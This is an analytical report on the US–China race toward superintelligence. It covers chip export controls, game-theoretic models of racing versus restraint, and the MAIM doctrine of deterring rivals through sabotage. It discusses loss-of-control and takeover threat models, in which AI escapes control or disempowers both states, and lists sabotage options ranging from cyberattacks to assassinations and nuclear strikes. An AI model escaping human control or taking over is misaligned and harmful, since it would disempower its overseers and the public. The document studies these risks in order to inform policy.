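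As long as American companies lead, delaying Chinese ones does not postpone the first superintelligence. It could even bring superintelligence slightly closer, because American buyers can get the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China. A longer lead helps to delay superintelligence only if the leader uses it to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for racing in 2024, writing that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by pausing to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that the argument assumes a government that would want to use its lead this way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Trump's remarks in September support their reply, because he treated the lead as a reason to keep going.

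The value of the controls also depends on how close superintelligence is. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* defended the H200 decision by arguing that AI progress had plateaued. It argued that, without a breakthrough in sight, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and might achieve little. But progress accelerated in 2026, so the same reasoning now favours stricter controls. The administration has moved partly in that direction with the remote-access rule. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the rule to strain relations after the year's summits.

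The main objection to the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Yang concedes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that the leading software frameworks are foreign, but argues that outside pressure often stimulates innovation. Without access to the best parts, Chinese engineers have to find advances in chip architecture, software and system design, and may avoid what Yang calls the West's "brute-force aesthetic" of piling up computing power and electricity. China also has plentiful electricity and millions of factories where it can test and improve its AI.

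Yang's argument is strongest over a decade or more, because a domestic chip industry takes years to build, while a shortage of chips slows training immediately. If superintelligence arrives in two or three years, the controls will probably have slowed China more than they helped it, but over fifteen years the United States may have encouraged a competitor it can no longer restrain. But it is hard to say how much of China's effort the controls have caused. Beijing wants self-reliance in many technologies and would probably have wanted its own AI chips anyway, though perhaps less urgently.

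### How talk of a race can start one

In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes the same argument coming up often in conversations about AI safety. According to this argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot do so unless China slows down too. Since China will not slow down, America cannot either.

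The third step is a claim about China's intentions, and many who make it told Thompson they were not experts on China. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the claim outright in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Beijing did dismiss the American calls for a slowdown in September. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) says Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold China back. But those calls came from American executives whose own government was refusing to slow down, so China's response does not show what it would do if the United States slowed.

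Acting on the assumption that the two countries are racing can make it come true. If American officials believe that China is racing, they relax rules on their own companies and restrict China's supply of chips. Chinese officials see the restrictions and hear the talk of dominance without knowing what the Americans privately believe. They may conclude that the United States means to get ahead and stay there, and spend more on catching up. American officials can then cite that spending as proof that they were right. This is a security dilemma, and it can begin with a mistaken belief. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to if the idea of a race takes hold.

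Some of the people who spread the idea of a race also profit from it. Leading the Future, a political group supported by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would help China gain "global AI superiority". The group raised more than $125 million in a year, Ferguson reports. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had inside information about a foreign threat and an interest in exaggerating it. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States was ahead, but the alarm helped justify a large increase in its missile force.

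So far there is more evidence for the American half of this spiral than for the Chinese half. American officials have repeatedly cited China as their reason for avoiding regulation. China's clearest reaction is its drive for self-reliance in chips, which also has other causes. The *Qiushi* article complains about export controls but proposes cooperation as the remedy.

### The case that the rivalry is real

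The best argument for taking the race seriously is that a cautious American government would plan for what China could do, whatever its leaders intend today. Intentions can change quickly, while data centres, chip factories and skilled researchers take years to acquire. Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) argues that China has talent, political will and long-term investment, and lacks only the best chips. It warns that America's economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI.

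Commercial competition strengthens this argument. A company that wants to sell a better coding assistant needs a model that is good at programming, and such a model also helps to build its successor. Zhipu and Tencent could therefore approach recursive self-improvement for ordinary business reasons, without an order from Beijing. If China's leaders then decided that superintelligence was within reach and would be decisive, they could direct the companies' chips and staff to a single project, and the United States might learn of the decision late. On this view, American talk of a race did not create the danger, so softening that language would not remove it.

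This is a good reason for the United States to keep a lead and watch Chinese laboratories closely, but a weaker reason to go as fast as possible. If the American lead is seven months and China is short of chips, American companies could give up some of that lead and still be ahead. How much they could give up depends on how quickly China could make progress if it decided to race. Chinese planners have at least as much reason to prepare for a dash by the United States, because they see stronger American models, more chips and a president who promises to stay in front.

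For now, American companies will probably determine when superintelligence first arrives, because their Chinese competitors are several months behind. China influences that date mainly by giving Washington a reason not to slow American companies down.

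## When racing is rational: models of the choice

The United States could slow down a little without losing its lead, but its leaders will do so only if they think it serves them better than racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is one way to examine that choice. A modeler lists each player's options, assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices, and finds each player's best reply to the other. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

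Several models of this kind cover the race to AGI or superintelligence, and their results differ on whether sensible governments would race. A small example shows most of the reasons for the difference.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and each gets 0. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −100. A catastrophe is worth −400 to each state, whoever causes it. If one state races alone, the risk of catastrophe is p, and otherwise that state wins. If both race, the risk is q, and if there is no catastrophe, each has an equal chance of winning, so each state's average payoff in that case is 0.

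| What happens | Average payoff | p = 0.1, q = 0.2 | p = 0.3, q = 0.4 | p = 0.3, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A state races while its rival holds back | 100(1 − p) − 400p | 90 − 40 = 50 | 70 − 120 = −50 | 70 − 120 = −50 |
| A state holds back while its rival races | −100(1 − p) − 400p | −90 − 40 = −130 | −70 − 120 = −190 | −70 − 120 = −190 |
| Both race | −400q | −80 | −160 | −240 |

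With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings 50 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −80 instead of −130 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get −80, although each would get 0 if both held back. A promise to hold back means little, because each state would gain by breaking it.

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, a state does better to hold back if its rival does, since racing alone would bring a payoff of −50. If the rival races, the state does better to race too, because its payoff is −160 if it races and −190 if it holds back. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable outcomes.

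With p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, a state does better by holding back even if its rival races, with a payoff of −190 rather than −240. This is because a second racer would add so much danger that the state would rather lose the race than join it.

Two conditions separate these cases. A state gains by racing against a restrained rival only if p is below 0.2, and by joining a rival's race only if q is below 0.25 + 0.75p. These conditions also allow a fourth game, chicken. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, each state wants to race if the other holds back but not if the other races, so each has a reason to commit to racing first.

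In a trust dilemma, it can be rational for a state to hold back without being certain that its rival will do the same. Let x be the probability that the rival holds back. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, holding back has an expected payoff of −190(1 − x), and racing has an expected payoff of −50x − 160(1 − x). Holding back is therefore better if x is above 0.375.

### Why a race makes AI less safe

The example assumes that risk rises when both states race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of the published models, explains why it might. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

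Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where n is the number of teams and μ is the importance of capability relative to cutting safety. Below that cap, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and falls as capability matters more.

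The race can become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if no team knows any capability, a risk of one in three if each team knows only its own, and five in twelve if both teams know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team rarely wins. If all capabilities are public, a strong team also cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind.

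There is an exception when enmity is low and skill matters little. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when all capabilities are public. But for bitter rivals, the result counts against Kreps's hope that states would be safer if they could track each other's progress.

The model's main weakness is that every team has to take part and one of them always builds the AI. Teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they learn about a rival to agree on a slower pace or respond if the rival speeds up.

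### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Much of the case for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which China would keep racing whatever America did. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises behind this argument but conclude against racing. They assume that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

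On these premises, racing invites an attack by whichever state is behind. An AI able to defeat any army would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. They would have little time to learn how to control it, because only a very fast rise in capability could keep rivals from catching up. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end American democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

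They argue that with dangers this large, both states would prefer that neither race. Their illustrative payoffs for each state are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This supports their view that verification "could be far from perfect" and still work.

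But in another example from the same paper, restraint requires much more trust. An American government estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds. On these estimates, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one. Adding the risk that racing causes a war would lower that figure, but nobody knows by how much. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore makes a good case that mutual restraint could be stable, but a weaker case that states could easily reach it.

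*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, reduces the dispute to one formula. It assumes that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one side races or both do. The game is then a trust dilemma if that risk is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. This threshold is 100/500, or 20 percent, with the payoffs in the essay's worked example, and 1 percent for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good.

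The harm from losing does not appear in the formula, because a state cannot lose to a rival that holds back. The essay correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. However, fear of losing does make trust harder. If the harm from losing were 300 instead of 100 in the worked example, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, a state would need to be 69 percent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 38 percent.

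The value of winning is also disputed. One commenter on the essay pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed this might accept a risk that a government thinking only of national survival would find unacceptable.

Some statements by company leaders fit the trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Taken literally, this describes a trust dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma he would want to carry on while the others paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said "I would prefer that", which fits either game, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer everyone pausing to everyone racing.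 Such statements are easy to make without meaning them. President Trump's remarks fit the prisoner's dilemma better, because he presents winning as a way to deal with the risks.

### Whether a worse catastrophe would deter anyone

It seems natural that a large enough catastrophe would deter everyone from racing. The finance scholar David Tan disputes this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In this model, two states are close to deploying AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the AI works as intended, and its owner gets a prize V, minus a share S that goes to the follower. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. Their expected payoffs are:

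Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys as soon as it would rather lead than follow. The catastrophe term is the same in both cases, so it cancels when the state compares them. The threshold for the prize is therefore I / ((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on the size of the catastrophe.

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires a prize above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Suppose π is 0.7, D is 400, I is 10 and the winner takes everything. States then deploy for any prize above 14, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 186. If the prize is 100, a state's expected payoff is −60 if it deploys and −120 if it lets the rival deploy. Doubling D raises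 the second threshold to 357 but leaves the first at 14, so a worse catastrophe lowers the expected payoff from deployment without making deployment less likely.

If a state thinks it is more careful than its rival, a larger catastrophe gives it more reason to deploy first. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.6. Deploying first then reduces the expected loss by a tenth of D. With D at 400, this is worth 40, more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan cites Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as having justified speeding up in this way.

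*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds instead that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest. In its model, two states choose between racing and pausing, which means taking full precautions. A racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, so its safety level s is 0.85, while a pausing state that wins causes none. C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means it is twice as bad as a safe win is good. W is the winner's advantage, and equals 1 if the loser gets nothing. Racing multiplies a state's odds of beating a pausing rival by e^B, where B is (1 − s)/σ and σ measures uncertainty about who will win. L is a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice.

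If its rival pauses, the state also pauses when C is at least W(1 − e^(−B))L/(1 − s) − 1. If its rival races, the state still pauses when C is at least sW(e^B − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1.

For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if the winner's advantage shrinks to 0.7. If σ doubles instead, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by cutting corners when the result depends more on luck.

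The result can differ when one side is ahead. If the lead is twice what a racer gains by skipping precautions, then under the formulas the leader pauses however mild a catastrophe would be, because it will probably win anyway. The follower has a chance to overtake, so it races unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. The risk for the United States is that a comfortable lead could make its own restraint sensible without making restraint sensible for China.

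The size of the prize does not explain why the two models disagree, since Roussel and colleagues find that a moratorium is possible even under Tan's assumption that the loser gets nothing. The models disagree for two other reasons.

The choice depends partly on whether both states can hold back. In Tan's model, a state either deploys or lets its rival deploy, so somebody always takes the risk. If both could hold back, a state could avoid the catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect its choice. Tan contrasts this model with an earlier one by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The earlier model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan's covers a race already under way.

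The models also differ on whether one state's restraint makes the world safer if the other races. In Tan's model it does not, because the risk is the same whichever state deploys. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of beating an evenly matched racer, and would then win safely. Its restraint therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent, which matters a lot if the catastrophe is bad enough.

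The worked example can reproduce Tan's result. If a second racer adds no danger, so that p equals q, joining a rival's race is worth 100(1 − p) more than holding back, however bad the catastrophe. This applies only when the rival is certain to race, and the best reply to a rival that holds back still depends on the size of the catastrophe.

Tan's assumptions fit the last weeks before a deployment better than the years leading up to it, when each side can still change course and see whether the other does. The moratorium model also generously assumes that during a pause one of the two states still builds superintelligence, and does so without risk. Under a real moratorium, neither state would get superintelligence, and nobody knows whether full precautions would remove the danger.

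### What the models imply about timing

Most of these models do not include dates or durations. In *Racing to the Precipice*, cutting safety helps a team finish first, but the model gives no finish date. *The Manhattan Trap* favours slow, cooperative development without specifying how slow. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once. They suspect that in a game played over time, a state would pause until it valued getting ahead of its rival more than further safety work.

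Tan leaves the best date for deployment to future research. The model does imply that states would not wait voluntarily once the prize was above the lower threshold, and that this threshold is low if deployment is cheap. It also suggests that good monitoring lets a leader take its time while its rival is far behind. Near the end of the race, though, a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

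*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Splitting the same total among more firms also makes it arrive sooner, because they shift resources from safety to speed.

The most useful model for timing is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance their capability, at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety, meaning research and institutional preparation, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. A disaster can happen whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Pacing means keeping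 capability level with safety.

The result depends on the hazard rate, which measures the danger of racing. If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race. Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still stable but always racing is not. The lower cutoff is the extra growth both firms get if they race instead of pace, and the upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

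Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 35 percent, a year of its rival's progress cuts it by 18 percent, and safety advances at half speed. If the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the cutoffs are yearly risks of about 5 and 14 percent. Profit-seeking firms would therefore accept a risk that few members of the public would accept. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They would slow down sooner if they also cared about the harm to others.

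If superintelligence is two years of full-speed work away and safety advances at half speed, pacing from a level start takes four years, a delay of two years. If the firms are already ahead of safety by six months of full-speed work, they must first stop for a year, so superintelligence takes five years. Faster safety research shortens the delay. It also makes firms more willing to accept the delay, because both cutoffs fall as g rises.

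Waiting too long to start pacing can make it impossible. If capability is far enough ahead of safety, the leading firm keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth during a long pause and the existing systems would remain dangerous throughout.

The same model weakens the case for treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If firms start level and can see each other's progress immediately, permanent pacing is stable whenever both would gain from it. Each firm knows that dashing ahead would bring only a brief advantage, because its rival would respond by racing. Two firms could still race out of mistrust, but they would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

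Secrecy can bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden for six months, until it releases a model. If developing safely means advancing at half speed, a firm could secretly race for those six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing fails if the delay before progress becomes visible is too long. This is a practical problem because the leading companies have unreleased models.

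*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists, studies firms that can stop but not restart. If each firm sees immediately when a rival stops, they stop by the point where the risk of going further outweighs the profit from continuing after a rival has stopped. Competition raises this limit. In one of the paper's examples, the limit is 3.5 units of technology for firms that compete for market share, but 1.0 for firms that split the market evenly whatever they do. If superintelligence requires 3 units, only the competing firms could reach it.

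If firms learn slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can be stable. It is the only stable outcome if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. Faster detection does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem.

These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close is a reason to cut safety. When firms can respond to each other, one that quickly learns a rival has sped up can react, and the expected reaction discourages the rival from speeding up.

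### Where the models are too simple

Most of the models of states treat each country as a single person. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government also competes in an election every four years, which can reward policies that harm the country later. The people who decide whether to race may also benefit more from winning than everyone else does. Katzke and Futerman fear that a superintelligence could give a few officials or executives power over their own country. Those people might gain from a victory that left most citizens worse off.

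Both of the Fudenberg and Koh papers are about firms, though the economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A firm's losses stop at bankruptcy, but a state that loses the race may fear for its independence, which could make states more reluctant than firms to hold back first.

Adding players usually makes restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with e = 1, μ = 2 and no information about capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent. More teams can make the race slightly safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. A state also needs more confidence in each rival when there are more of them. In the worked example, it had to be 38 percent sure that a single rival would hold back. With four rivals acting independently,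 any of which could start the race, it would have to be about 78 percent sure of each.

Nobody knows the true risks. The 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues use for racing comes partly from the 2023 expert survey that Rendall and colleagues also cite, in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey had no question about how much a race would add to that chance, which is what matters to a state choosing between racing and holding back.

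Two governments may also disagree about the risks. Suppose Washington believes that p is 0.1 and q is 0.2, while Beijing believes that they are 0.3 and 0.4. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but because Washington races, Beijing prefers to race too. The less worried government's choice determines what both do, so alarm in only one government would not be enough to stop a race.

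Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are becoming more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Although expert and public concern has clearly grown, it is weak evidence of how a particular president weighs a catastrophe against winning the race.

Finally, most of the models end when somebody wins, but the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, which could also escape control. The LessWrong essay's author told a commenter that if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe and the risk was high enough, restraint could become the best choice whatever the rival did.

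The prize is also smaller if winning is less decisive, for example because nuclear weapons still protect the loser. If winning in the worked example were worth 30 instead of 100, and losing were worth −30, holding back would be the best response to a restrained rival at any risk above 7 percent, instead of above 20 percent.

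## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that is behind in the race to superintelligence can threaten to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds. Most models of the race leave out this option and allow states only to race or hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built their 2025 strategy around this threat and named the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

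Under MAIM, a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the possible measures from mildest to most severe. The list starts with cyberattacks and hired criminals who cut cables or blow up buildings, and moves on to the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missiles and nuclear weapons. Some of the nuclear weapons would explode high in the atmosphere and burn out electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks the severe measures are much less likely than the mild ones.

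The threat of sabotage covers only some AI projects, and rivals would be expected to leave alone a data centre that only runs consumer services. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the clearest case for sabotage is a huge fleet of AIs that designs the next generation without human researchers. They distinguish this extreme form of recursive self-improvement from current research, in which AI assists people.

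### Prediction and recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, and a reader can accept either without the other. The prediction is that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, because they have the motive and the means. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would need no new orders.

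There is little sign so far that this threat restrains anyone, and President Trump has refused to slow American companies down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr judged early in 2026 that neither government seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. The leading state has not noticed the threat, so the threat cannot yet be slowing it down. The prediction could still be right, because it is about what states will do when a rival gets close.

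The recommendation is that states turn this situation into a stable standoff, which would take constant work to maintain. They would agree on an escalation ladder, a known sequence of responses from mild to severe, so that a worried state could show its alarm without starting a war. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also talk regularly about which projects they consider dangerous, and let each other check them.

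To maintain deterrence, each state would have to leave its AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against defences that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney concludes that a supporter of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let rivals see what the companies were doing and stop it with a cyberattack instead of a missile. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which is harder if a foreign government can easily break into the companies that hold it.

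Whether the standoff is worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a MAIM crisis that ends in nuclear war, a long joint slowdown, and an American dash to superintelligence that China does not try to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of keeping superintelligence under control is 60 percent with the dash and 80 percent with the slowdown, and that nuclear war and loss of control both have zero value. Someone who values a future shared with China as much as one led by America should then prefer MAIM if its risk of nuclear war is below 25 percent. For someone who values the shared future a fifth less, the threshold falls to about 6 percent. People who agree on all the facts about MAIM can therefore still disagree about whether it is desirable.

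### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Whereas MAD threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM works by denial, since the rival ends the project before it succeeds. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By the following spring, the United States was at war with Iran.

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. A nuclear attack is also unmistakable, so a government knows when to carry out its threat, but under MAIM it would have to judge whether a research project had become dangerous enough to justify sabotage.

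Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful, because MAD survived even though its assumptions never held perfectly. They add that MAIM does not require a state to prove who attacked it, because a project whose training runs keep failing falls behind no matter who is responsible.

This is true of the delay, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to warn the leader that it has crossed a line, and anonymous sabotage would be a poor warning. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so a company might blame a software fault or the wrong country. To make the warning clear, the attacker would have to admit what it had done, which would make retaliation more likely.

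The threat of sabotage may also not deter a state from trying. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the strategy, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100, giving up is worth 0, and rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. If a failed attempt leaves the state no worse off than giving up, trying is worth 20 on average. The threat deters the state only if a failed attempt would leave it more than 25 worse off than giving up.

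Destroying data centres that also serve paying customers might cost that much, but a cyberattack that only spoils a training run probably would not. So the mildest forms of sabotage, which carry the least risk of war, are also the least likely to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money and effort protecting its projects, which would leave less for research. If rivals reserved their most severe threats for fully autonomous research, the state might choose a less dangerous method. And if it hid its work and refused to negotiate, other countries would have good evidence of its intentions. Much of this would slow a state down rather than deter it, but a slower race could also delay the arrival of superintelligence.

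### Whether a rival would expect to lose everything

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, assuming that the United States is in the lead and China makes the threat. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China therefore takes action that delays American development by at least six months. The third is that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70 percent and each of the other two about 60 percent if the earlier ones hold, so the probability of all three is about 25 percent.

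The second premise requires that China see the danger in time, be able to stop the project, and be willing to accept the consequences. Even a state that could easily destroy every American data centre would have no reason to do so unless it knew what was happening and feared it.

China could fear two outcomes. The United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which the Communist Party might fall or China might cease to be a great power. Or the Americans might lose control of their superintelligence, which could then disempower both countries. China's nuclear weapons are a reason to doubt the first danger, but they would help much less against the second, because there might be no government left in charge to deter.

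Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the theory starts from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Delaney questioned this claim because China is probably only months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of a few months could become decisive once AI did all the research, and that most of the leading companies are planning for this. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They argue that a government cannot base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

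But China's leaders would have to believe it too. Delaney notes that more influential people in China than in America seem to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If those people are wrong, an American success could surprise them. Predicting what a new technology will do is also much harder than finding out who is building it, so a government with good spies would not necessarily be frightened. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 suggests that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached official circles, but it presents the danger as one to humanity rather than as an American victory.

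China could also decide that it does not need sabotage because it can keep up by stealing models, although its shortage of chips would limit how widely it could run them.

The United States could try to make China less afraid by promising not to use superintelligence against it. But if the United States had a decisive advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI, with a rule that it must never help to overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. China would need some way to check that the rule was there and worked, and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on its own power.

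Russia fits this premise better than China does because it has little hope of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja think American assurances would not comfort Russia. They expect that countries in this position might even prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's best models. Most discussions of MAIM concern the two leading countries, but a country that is no longer competing has less to lose by stopping the race.

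### Whether a rival could see it coming

MAIM depends on states knowing when a rival is close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) considers this MAIM's most serious weakness. Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's progress. American spies might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was about to pull ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new kind of model that gave China the lead.

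Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A secret project at a well-guarded company would be harder to spot than DeepSeek, which was not hiding and gave its model away.

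Even with a perfect view of a data centre from outside, a government could not answer the most important question, which is whether the chips are doing AI research or answering customers' questions. They use power and give off heat in both cases. To tell the difference, the government needs someone inside the company or access to its computers.

Inside access does not remove the uncertainty either. METR had Anthropic's cooperation, but its estimate of the speed-up there still ranged from 1.5 times to nearly 3 times. If a foreign spy obtained the same figures, the president who received them would be just as unsure.

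Some of the difficulties are smaller than Arnold suggests. China could concentrate on the three companies that build the strongest models, even though, as he points out, at least a dozen American laboratories and several European ones are developing frontier AI, many of them at more than one site. American companies are also easier to spy on than Chinese ones, because their security is weak and Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few limits on counterintelligence. This helps MAIM in one respect, because China is behind and so has more need to spy on its rival.

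The same spying can speed up the race. An agent who learns how close a company is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, and the company cannot tell which the agent came to learn. During the Cold War, the superpowers tolerated some of each other's spying because it helped keep the peace, but satellite photographs of a missile base did not show the other side how to build a better missile. Arnold adds that a state near a breakthrough would have good reason to spread false information to look further behind.

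The time available to react depends on how fast AI improves once it does all the research. Arnold cites Nick Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, which would last minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the takeoff at months to years, which they think is plenty of time for sabotage. The evidence so far supports their view, since OpenAI's agents took seven months to double the share of short research tasks they completed. But people were still directing that research, so its pace is only a rough guide to how fast AI would improve without them.

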